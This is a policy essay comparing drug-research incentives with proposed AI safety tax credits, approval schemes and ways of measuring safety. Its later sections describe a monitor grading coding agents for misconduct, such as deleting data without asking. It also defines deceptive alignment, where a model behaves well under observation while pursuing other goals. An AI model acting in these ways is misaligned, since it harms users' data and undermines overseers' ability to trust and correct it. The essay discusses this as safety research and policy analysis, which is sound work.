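# Where pharmaceutical research incentives fail as models for AI safety subsidies

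## How drug research incentives work and who wants to copy them for AI safety

Pharmaceutical research incentives are payments and legal privileges that governments, and sometimes charities, offer companies for developing medicines that the market would not otherwise reward. The best-known set comes from the Orphan Drug Act, which the US Congress passed in 1983 to encourage drugs for rare diseases. Since 2025, a US advocacy group and two law professors at the University of Alabama have separately proposed tax credits for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the harm AI systems may cause, including by acting against their developers' intentions. The professors cite the Orphan Drug Act as their precedent. The advocacy group does not, but its credit works in the same basic way, with the government refunding a percentage of what a company spends on approved types of research.

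### Why some diseases attract little research

A drug company pays for years of laboratory work and clinical trials before it sells anything, and it normally recovers that money from sales. If a disease has few patients, sales may never cover the cost. Congress found that a company could reasonably expect to lose money on drugs for conditions such as Huntington's disease and muscular dystrophy, according to the opening findings of the Orphan Drug Act, reprinted on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Orphan Drug Act*. The Act subsidizes drugs for rare diseases. It counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or if it affects more but nobody could reasonably expect US sales to repay the cost of developing the drug and bringing it to market.

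Malaria and tuberculosis have millions of patients, but most of them live in countries that can pay very little for a new drug. The FDA's *Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* lists both diseases and offers a special reward for treatments.

In August 2026, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, gave a more general account of why markets undersupply innovation. This happens when much of an innovation's benefit goes to people who never buy it (a spillover), or when imitators can copy it cheaply. It also happens when a few large buyers, usually governments, can bargain the price below what would repay the cost of inventing it, or when political pressure holds prices down. The gap between an innovation's value to society and its price can be large. By the Center's figures, the capacity to make three billion COVID-19 vaccine courses a year was worth about $5,800 per course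 to the world, and buyers paid between $6 and $40.

### Push and pull

Funders have two ways of closing such a gap. Push funding, such as a research grant, lowers the cost of doing research whether or not the research succeeds. Pull funding, such as a prize, is money or rights that a company receives only after achieving a stated result. The Center for Global Development recommends pull funding when a funder knows what it needs but not who is best placed to supply it. The funder then pays nothing for failures. With push funding, the funder bears part of the loss when a project fails, but nobody has to describe the result in advance.

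The orphan drug credit, in section 45C of the US tax code, is push funding. Once the FDA designates a drug as an orphan drug, the company can subtract part of the cost of the required clinical testing from its tax bill, and it keeps the credit even if the drug fails. The credit is 25 percent of that cost, according to *Tax credit for orphan drug research* from the White House budget office (OMB). The 2017 tax law halved the rate from 50 percent. *Cameron's Law* (2025), a summary by the bill tracker Congress Docket, describes a February 2025 bill that would restore the 50 percent rate.

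Exclusive marketing rights are pull funding, although the Treasury pays nothing. For seven years after approving a designated drug, the FDA cannot approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease unless the first company consents or cannot supply enough. The company can charge more than it could with a competitor, so patients and insurers pay for the incentive. A court had interpreted this right broadly, but a February 2026 law restored the FDA's narrower interpretation that it covers only the approved use, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029*.

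A company that wins approval for a drug against a rare childhood disease can receive a priority review voucher, which speeds up the FDA's review of a different product. The FDA's *Rare Pediatric Disease Designation and Priority Review Voucher Programs* page confirms that the company may sell the voucher to another company. The voucher cuts the review from ten months to about six, and vouchers sell for more than $100 million, according to JD Supra's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* reports that the FDA has awarded 63 vouchers across 47 rare childhood diseases since 2012. The program lapsed in late 2024. The February 2026 law revived it until September 30, 2029, and the FDA has since issued the first voucher for a drug approved after the lapse,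 as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026).

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, any company's product that meets a specification set in advance. The first began in 2009 with $1.5 billion in funding for pneumococcal vaccines suited to low-income countries. Only a few have followed, which the Center for Global Development attributes to the large sums involved, the time it takes to design a commitment and the shortage of institutions able to run one.

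### Why an AI developer may spend too little on safety

AI safety research includes several kinds of technical work. Alignment research tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it arrives at its output. Other researchers attack a model before release to find inputs that make it misbehave (red-teaming), or measure whether it could help someone build a weapon. Much of this work needs access to the newest models, so a good deal of it takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

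A developer that pays for safety research does not collect all of the benefit. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), by one of the two Alabama professors, calls this an "appropriability problem". If a firm pays to find a new safety technique and then shares it, competitors can use it for nothing. If customers value safety, the firm has a reason to keep the technique secret, which would protect its return but leave other firms' systems no safer.

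Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies capture the rewards of powerful systems while the public carries the gravest risks, including malicious use and loss of human control. A company that does not pay for external harm, meaning harm that falls on others, has less reason to spend money preventing it. Economists usually prescribe a tax or legal liability for activities that injure others, and a subsidy for research whose benefits leak to others. The case for a safety credit is most straightforward if the main problem is that the benefits of safety research leak to others.

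Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. That ratio does not by itself establish underinvestment, because no one knows what the right ratio would be. Supporters of a credit also point to OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new "superalignment" team working on severe risks from AI. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, and Arbel puts the share the team received at 1 to 2 percent. This is better evidence of underinvestment than the ratio, because OpenAI had announced how much it thought the work deserved.

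Economic theory gives the argument qualified support. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build services on it, for instance travel agencies with a booking chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for and then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. In the model, each firm's cost per unit of output is

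c = a + b / N^β

Here N is the effective amount of safety training data behind the firm's chatbot, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The term b sets how much imperfect training adds to the cost, through accidents such as bad legal advice to a customer, and β sets how fast that added cost falls as N grows. The provider's training raises N for every firm at once. But the provider earns money only through the fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms, so the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for the welfare of the market as a whole.

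Tsoy found that downstream firms, by contrast, generally respond to competition by investing more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit, since a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. So a market does not underfund every kind of safety work. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, however, and excludes catastrophic risks, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel stress most. A separate model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn covers the race to build more general systems. Its finding supplied the headline of the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

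### The advocacy group's credit

The more concrete of the two tax proposals dates from March 2025 and fills two pages, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. Axios reported that month that the group would press Republicans in Congress to put it into the budget bill they were then preparing. A developer would receive a tax credit of 25 percent of its qualifying investments, on three conditions:

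- It spends more on AI security research than it did the year before.
- It publishes the findings, with redactions where security calls for them.
- It maintains a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document that sets out how the developer assesses the risks of its models and what precautions it takes, including human oversight and a procedure for incidents.

The group uses "security" as an umbrella term for eight areas of qualifying research: AI governance, AI security in the narrower sense (protection against attacks and unauthorized access), AI safety (robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. The US Treasury and its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), would administer the credit and could consult technical agencies on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give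 companies time to plan and oblige Congress to look at the results.

*AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation by the group's Iskandar Haykel, argues for the credit partly because safety research benefits the public without necessarily benefiting the developer, and the credit gives the developer a financial return on that spillover. Haykel also argues that the drive to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals pushes developers further towards capability, and that research on controlling AI systems matters more to national security as the systems become more capable. Haykel calls the required document a Preparedness Framework and wants it to contain more, including what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Because a company that makes a loss owes no income tax for the credit to reduce, Haykel suggests that it might receive the credit in cash or sell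 it.

Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel takes 25 percent of that spending, $10 million, and treats it as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, whereas a tax credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill. The memo's wording suggests the larger sum.

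The rule on rising spending is also unclear. Haykel says it ensures that the credit encourages new research and does not subsidize existing work, but the example applies the 25 percent to the whole $40 million. On that reading, if Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, an extra $1 million of research would earn it a $10 million credit, and nearly all of the subsidy would go to research it was already paying for. If it had spent $41 million the year before, it would get nothing. A credit on the increase alone would come closer to what Haykel describes.

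### The law professors' scheme

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want a broader set of measures, and their proposal has changed between versions. Their 2025 draft was titled *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Its abstract, published in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), lists four mechanisms: rewards for safety research, consumer credits for buying safe AI, escalating tax penalties for companies that fail to comply, and public safety research funded by those penalties.

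The tax scholar Doron Narotzki reviewed the draft and added detail to the outline. As Narotzki describes it, the research credit is inspired by the orphan drug credit and covers verifiable spending on work such as alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks and training staff in secure design. Buyers would get their credit for AI products that meet standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), much as they have for efficient appliances and electric cars. Companies would pay a surcharge for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that causes foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. If a company claimed tax benefits and its system later failed badly, the government would take the benefits back, which tax lawyers call recapture.

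The abstract of the final article, *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026), lists three mechanisms. The research credit and the consumer incentives remain. The third is redistribution, which recaptures tax benefits from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety initiatives. Escalating penalties are no longer a separate mechanism. This matters because recapture can take back only what the government has already given, so unlike a penalty, it would not affect a reckless company that never claimed the credit.

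The paper emphasizes rewards partly for political reasons. Its final version is written for policymakers in Washington who see AI as a race against China and resist rules that would bind only American firms. It argues that tax incentives can "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable". Arbel made the same case to a wider audience in April 2026, adding that such measures do not require senators to defend restrictions on US companies.

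That April essay contains the most direct appeal to drug policy. Arbel calls the Orphan Drug Act a "blueprint" and credits it with hundreds of approvals over the following decades and with creating a category of treatments that the market had nearly abandoned. Arbel adds that drug companies were already rich, so the tax credit worked by changing where they invested additional money. Arbel also borrows from pull incentives. Firms that lead on safety would get priority in federal purchasing and faster security clearances, and a developer that published a safety technique could collect modest patent royalties from competitors that adopted it.

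The count of approvals is right. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* (2024) puts it at more than 500 since 1983, and orphan drugs made up just under half of all FDA approvals between 2017 and 2021. But the count doesn't show how much of this the tax credit caused. Companies received the credit together with seven years of exclusivity, research grants and a waiver of FDA fees, and some of the drugs would have reached the market anyway. Of 491 new orphan drugs approved between 1990 and 2022, 100 were also approved for common diseases, where ordinary sales could help repay the cost. Only 4 to 6 percent of rare diseases have an approved drug. Arbel can fairly claim that a package of incentives shifted an industry's research, but the record is much weaker evidence for a tax credit by itself, which both AI proposals put first.

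No legislature appears to have enacted, or to be considering, a tax credit for AI safety research. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about a similar policy, a tax incentive for companies whose models pass an independent security audit. Its question, *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a law…* (2025), noted that no such legislation had got beyond the proposal stage. The closest bill in Congress, H.R. 6402, would fund safe AI research through grants, according to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*. Other lawmakers want to tax AI instead. For example, Representative Greg Casar's bill, covered in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, would tax certain uses of AI and spend the revenue on jobs programs.

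Developers can already claim the general US research credit, in section 41 of the tax code, which treats safety and capability research alike. OpenAI has asked for rented computing power to count toward it, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports the request. A safety credit, meant to shift developers away from capability research, would therefore come on top of a subsidy that covers some of that research.

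### What the drug incentives rely on

Each drug incentive depends on an official milestone, an act or test result that someone other than the company receiving the incentive controls. The orphan credit becomes available when the FDA designates a drug, so the IRS doesn't need to know any pharmacology. Exclusivity and vouchers follow FDA approval, and an advance market commitment pays out when a product meets its specification. Approval in turn depends on a measurable benefit, because a clinical trial has an endpoint, the outcome used to decide whether the drug works.

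In Narotzki's summary, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede that AI safety has nothing like the clear regulatory endpoints of drug research, but reply that waiting for perfect measures would only favor capability work. They would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them later. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but it means paying for effort with no check on results, so the subsidy would depend heavily on a clear definition of the activity. An auditor can find clinical testing of a named drug for a named disease in a company's books, and the tax authority would need an equally firm definition of AI safety research.

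The drug incentives also assume that sales alone would not repay the research. If sales would have covered it, the subsidy pays the company for work it was going to do anyway. The payment can change a company's decision only if the company lacks enough reason to do the research without it. That may be true of a company with little cash, or of a rich one with more profitable projects.

The last condition is that the recipient did not cause the problem. This is so obvious in medicine that the Orphan Drug Act does not need to include it. A company that develops a treatment for Huntington's disease did not give anyone the disease, and its growth does not put more people at risk of it.

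## What a drug regulator certifies, and what that releases

The FDA makes three decisions about an orphan drug that affect what its developer receives. It designates the drug as a treatment for a named rare disease, it lets the company test the drug on people, and, if the trials go well, it approves the drug for sale. The company must wait for approval to receive exclusivity or a priority voucher, but not to claim the tax credit. An AI safety credit modeled on section 45C would therefore need a regulator that can establish what a company is testing, for what purpose and from what date, as the FDA does before approval, but the regulator would not have to certify that the research worked.

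### How section 45C limits the spending

Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions* gives the current wording of the law, which applies the credit to a company's "qualified clinical testing expenses". OpenJurist's *26 USC 45C* has the full definition of clinical testing, in an older version that still shows the 50 percent rate. Congress has since changed only the punctuation of that definition. Spending qualifies if it meets four conditions:

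- It pays for testing on people. Laboratory work and animal studies earn nothing.
- The trial runs under an FDA exemption for investigational drugs. Without one, federal law bars the company from shipping an unapproved drug to the hospitals that would test it.
- The trial takes place after the FDA designates the drug and before it approves the drug, and the company that holds the designation runs the trial or has someone run it on its behalf.
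- The trial concerns the designated disease. If the company also tries the drug against a common cancer, that work doesn't count.

Suppose a company spends $8 million on animal studies, wins designation for a rare muscle disease, and then spends $40 million on trials for that disease and $20 million on trials for a common one. Its credit is 25 percent of $40 million, or $10 million. If the drug fails, the company keeps the $10 million. If the FDA approves the drug and the company then runs another $12 million trial on the same disease, the credit stays at $10 million, because approval's only effect on the credit is to end the period in which trial spending qualifies.

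Other rules stop a company from collecting twice. Money from a grant doesn't count, and spending that earns the section 45C credit cannot also earn the general research credit in section 41. Trials abroad count only if the United States has too few patients to test. Section 45C counts all of what a company pays an outside contractor, while section 41 counts 65 percent. Because drug companies often hire contractors to run their trials, an auditor can often compare the claim with another firm's invoices.

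Congress had to tighten the definition of a rare disease to make it this easy to apply. The tax code originally called a disease rare if it occurred so infrequently that nobody could reasonably expect sales to repay the cost of a drug, which required a commercial forecast for every disease. According to the amendment history in Counsel Stack, a 1986 law added a threshold of 200,000 patients and applied it to spending from 1983 onward. The forecast now matters only for diseases above the threshold. Officials can check a patient count much more easily than a forecast, and they do it once, on the facts at the date of designation. The IRS then has little left to check in a claim besides the accounting.

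### Who could set the limits for AI research

For a tax credit, the lack of a designation matters more than the lack of an endpoint, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede. No agency designates a project as AI safety research before the money goes out, and nobody needs an agency's permission to begin one. A developer can start an interpretability project in January, fold it into a product team's work in the spring and describe the whole year's work as safety research on its tax return, and no outside record would contradict it.

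The eight research areas in the advocacy group's credit are too broad to fill this gap. They are about as specific as "rare diseases", whereas the FDA designates one drug for one disease.

Congress could create the missing step by having developers register each project with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. A developer would state the question, the models it will study and the budget, and could then claim credit only for later spending on that project. Drug trials already have public registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, finds that AI has no standard equivalent. Registration would fix a start date and give auditors a plan to compare with the accounts. But the FDA can usually decide whether a disease is rare by counting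 patients, and CAISI would have no similar count for deciding whether a project was safety research.

OMB describes the section 45C orphan credit as covering testing that the FDA requires. If Congress required developers to test their models before release, a credit that followed section 45C more closely would cover those tests. They would be easy to identify because each would involve a named model and a prescribed procedure. But alignment and interpretability research would mostly fall outside the credit, as laboratory drug discovery does under the orphan credit.

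The saving would also matter less to an AI developer. The physician's essay estimates that safety and quality work, including failed candidates, accounts for 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug, but a low single-digit percentage for an AI model. These figures are rough, and the AI estimate relies on older models. If they are close to right, a 25 percent cut in testing costs could determine whether a company tries to develop a drug for a rare disease, but would hardly affect whether an AI developer releases its next model.

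### The conditions available in December 2026

Both tax proposals rely on checks looser than designation. The advocacy group would require a public safety policy, and Arbel and Eyal-Cohen would use attestation and audits. By December 2026, versions of all three existed or companies had promised them, without any tax credit to encourage them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of the twelve companies that had published one, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54 percent. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development,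 and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. A tax official applying the advocacy group's condition would have to rely on the same documents, and their wording is so loose that the official could confirm little more than that a policy existed.

The condition may also add little to what the law already requires. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish such a policy and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of "violation" is still legally unclear. A developer covered by SB 53 would already meet much of what the credit requires by obeying state law.

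The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brings in people from outside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulatory.

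The Accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

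Congress could make a tax credit depend on these steps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the Accord carries no penalties, and in the paper's economic model it also fails to slow the race between developers. A tax credit might improve on that by giving companies a financial reason to keep a voluntary pledge, and the IRS can verify that a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor would monitor the safety of models, so a company could satisfy the auditor in a year when it did no new safety research.

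The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a loophole in the Accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The physician's essay notes that in drug development, the contractors, pharmacists and doctors involved in testing can lose their licenses or go to prison if they cut corners.

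Government evaluation might supply a more official milestone. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government (CGTN, 2026). By August the White House had a framework for evaluating models and had reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Unpublished criteria make a poor basis for a tax credit because companies could not plan their research around them and courts would struggle to review a denied claim.

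*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would give evaluation a legal basis. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | It can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
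| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | It must approve an advanced model before the developer releases it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | It sets safety standards and can block a release |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act's approval step is the closest of the three to the FDA's. The SAFE AI Act would reach further into companies by having evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

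At least one developer wants something similar. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require models to pass alignment evaluations before deployment, and also asked for independent assessment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Even so, official approval for AI models is now a realistic prospect, which it wasn't when the advocacy group published its credit in March 2025.

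### Why approving a model would not certify the research

If the MONITOR Act passed and the government approved a developer's next model, the IRS would know that one model had met the conditions for release. It could not tell from the approval whether the developer had made the model less capable, added filters that block dangerous requests, restricted who may use it, or applied a new alignment technique that the credit had helped pay for.

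We can learn more about the underlying research from a drug approval than from an evaluation of a frontier model, because of how companies run drug trials. Typically one group of patients takes the drug while a similar group takes a placebo or the existing treatment, and the difference between the groups shows what the drug did. The FDA also approves the same drug that the company researched, whereas a frontier model combines the results of many research decisions. Evaluators have no second copy of the model without the safety work, but they could ask for a rough substitute. A developer might train two small models, one with the new technique and one without, and submit the difference in test results. This evidence would be much closer to that from a drug trial, provided that the tests measured the right thing and that results from small models held for large ones.

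A method for reading a model's internal workings might prove useful only in a later generation of models or in a competitor's models. A reward tied to the developer's next approval would miss that benefit. It would also pay for research that made no difference, as long as the model passed.

A reward for approval could even penalize good research. If a developer's red team discovered that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the government blocked the release, the developer would receive no reward, even though the red team had done exactly what the public would want. A credit modeled on section 45C handles this case well because it also pays for unsuccessful trials.

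Approval of a general-purpose AI model would cover more uses than anyone had tested. The FDA approves a drug for an intended group of patients, and according to the physician's essay, a company that changes the drug needs new studies. Customers use a general-purpose model for tasks its evaluators never tried, and developers keep modifying it after release. The physician proposes approving AI models only for narrower uses. That would make an approval more informative, but developers would have to give up much of what they are selling.

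Arbel argues that subsidies should come before any of this is in place, because they would help produce the tests and benchmarks that later rules will need, and because AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a measure the law could simply require. Arbel adds that safety practices can precede regulation. The nuclear industry created its own standards body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and before regulators had codified the norms it promoted.

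This is a persuasive argument for push funding. Grants and credits do not depend on a milestone, so they can help to create one. Exclusivity and vouchers have to come later, because without a milestone nobody knows when to award them.

### Exclusive rights to a safety technique

Exclusivity would still be a problem even if a regulator could certify a safety technique perfectly. A monopoly on a drug for a rare disease raises its price, but one company can still supply every patient. A safety technique protects people only if it goes into the models that might harm them. If one developer had exclusive rights to a reliable method for detecting deception in AI systems, its competitors would go on releasing models without it. Some of their customers might switch to the safer product, but the people harmed by a competitor's model might not be customers of any AI company, so they couldn't protect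 themselves by switching.

To enforce exclusive rights to a safety measure, a regulator that approved AI models would have to reject a competitor's model because it contained that measure, much as the FDA refuses to approve rival versions of an orphan drug.

Arbel's own leading example shows the value of sharing. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and effectively let other manufacturers use the design for free. Its reward was its reputation. Volvo says seat belts have since saved more than a million lives. Seven years of exclusivity would have kept the design out of other companies' cars until 1966.

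Arbel would therefore attach compulsory licensing to the modest patent royalties. A developer that patented a safety technique would have to license it to everyone on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms, as is common for patents in technical standards. This answers the main objection to exclusivity, because no competitor would have to go without the technique. It also gives a rough measure of the technique's value without relying on a regulator, since competitors would tend to pay for techniques they found useful.

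The compulsory license has practical weaknesses. A patent holder would struggle to prove that a competitor owed royalties, because developers use many safety techniques during training, where outsiders cannot see them. A developer could also keep its technique secret instead of patenting it, which would leave the license with nothing to cover. A high royalty discourages competitors from adopting the technique, while a low one gives a very rich company little reason to do the research. Arbel's modest rate favors adoption, which seems right, but the tax credit must then provide most of the incentive for research.

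### Faster review and government contracts

A drug reviewed under a priority voucher still has to meet the usual standard, and if the drug is good, patients benefit from the earlier decision. Under an AI version of the voucher, a developer that did valuable safety research could release another model sooner, or sell that right to a competitor with a worse safety record.

Such a voucher would be worth nothing at present, because no federal statute makes a developer wait for approval. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a voucher would shorten a review meant to give evaluators time to find dangers. The regulator could assign more evaluators to the voucher holder's model so that they did the same work in fewer weeks. But some problems take time to find no matter how many people look, and the reward would still be an earlier release, which matters a great deal to developers. Critics quoted by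 Nolan already fear that Washington's unpublished evaluation rules may be determining who gets a head start.

Arbel's alternative is an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that demonstrate leadership in safety. Besides the purchasing priority and faster security clearances, members would get access to government datasets for safety research and "streamlined regulatory compliance". Arbel cites as a precedent Operation Warp Speed, the US program that used federal purchasing power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

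Procurement preference avoids the voucher's main fault because it doesn't have to speed up any release. A company can win a government contract with a model that has already been through a full review. The government also has its own reasons to buy safe systems, and as a customer it can set requirements without new legislation on AI. Access to datasets is an even better targeted reward, because the data is itself useful for safety research.

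Streamlined compliance is harder to judge. When Arbel wrote in April 2026, it could have meant little more than less paperwork. Under the MONITOR Act, it might include a shorter review before release, which would effectively make it a voucher. The Charter could exclude safety reviews from the streamlining and keep its other benefits without weakening Arbel's argument.

The Charter would still need someone to decide which companies had demonstrated leadership. Arbel's proposed tax reduction for customers who buy certified AI services, which might be worth 10 percent of the price, would also need someone to decide which services qualify. Arbel would certify properties such as resistance to adversarial inputs and to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals, and would update the criteria once or twice a year. Frequent updates make sense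 in a fast-moving field, but a developer could begin a long research project under one set of criteria and finish it under another. For a drug company, by contrast, the rarity of the disease is settled on the day of designation.

Arbel's last non-cash reward is prestige, in the form of a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" for perhaps three organizations a year, on condition that they published some of their safety practices or tools. Arbel cites the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognize workplaces with good safety practices and whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. That figure is weak evidence that recognition prevents injuries, because workplaces that are already safe have the best chance of joining. But a medal has an advantage over every reward that depends on a legal milestone, because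 a panel of researchers could award it for work they judged important, including work that stopped a release, without first writing a test for it to pass.

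## Measuring benefit to patients and measuring AI safety

Before the FDA approves a drug, a trial has usually measured what the drug does for patients. Exclusivity and vouchers depend on the result, and so does any judgment of whether a subsidy was worth the money. AI developers also test their products and publish the results. Their tests can measure common, visible failures about as well as a trial measures a drug's effects, but they are much worse at measuring the risk of a catastrophe.

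### How a trial turns benefit into a number

Suppose a company has a drug it hopes will prevent heart attacks. Before the trial starts, it chooses an endpoint, such as a heart attack within two years. It recruits patients and uses a computer to assign each one at random to the drug or to a control group that takes a placebo. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might favor the sickest patients, or those most likely to take their pills, and nobody could separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the doctors' choices. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Many trials also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the drug (blinding), so that their expectations don't affect the result.

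The company deals with chance by enrolling enough patients. Say that 10 percent of patients on the placebo will have a heart attack, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 7 percent. The number of patients it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the drug does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80 percent power). With rates of 0.10 and 0.07, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 patients per group. The company should expect about 135 heart attacks in the control group and 95 in the treatment group.

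Trials must be far larger when the events they measure are rare. If heart attacks were a thousand times rarer and the drug still prevented 30 percent of them, each group would need about 1.5 million patients.

### Where AI testing resembles a trial

A developer can run a good controlled comparison between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes one that used 54,218 tasks employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same conversations up to the last turn and had each model produce that turn, while another AI model simulated the software tools they called. An automated monitor graded the results for misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

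Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. This design has one advantage over a drug trial, because a doctor cannot give the same patient two treatments at the same time and compare the outcomes.

However, the comparison doesn't show which research deserves the credit, because OpenAI changed the data it used in the first stage of training, the way it graded the model's behavior later on, and the model's capabilities.

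Trial methods also suit some questions about misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person can accomplish with an AI model's help, which it calls "harmful capability uplift", instead of testing the model alone. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with or without the model, then compare the two groups' success rates as in an ordinary trial.

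### Why the method stops short of catastrophe

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have in mind. A trial can detect a fall from 10 percent to 7 percent because researchers can observe both rates, but nobody has been able to observe the rate of such AI catastrophes.

There is also no control group. If Congress passed a safety credit and ten years went by without a catastrophe, nobody could compare that outcome with what would have happened without the credit. Assigning the credit to developers at random would not help much, because there are only a few frontier developers and an accident at one of them could harm people who had never used its products.

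A developer can still run its model many times and count the failures. For the worst kinds of failure the count is often zero, which leaves the question of how high the true rate could be. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

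(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. Even that may not be enough, because a model that handled 100 million tasks a day and failed once in a million would fail 100 times a day.

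In the Codex comparison, neither model received a level 4 flag, the grade for misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their rate of about one in 18,000. To lower that bound to one in a million, OpenAI would need about three million tasks, some 55 times as many. That would be expensive but possible for a developer, whereas no drug company could recruit three million patients for a trial.

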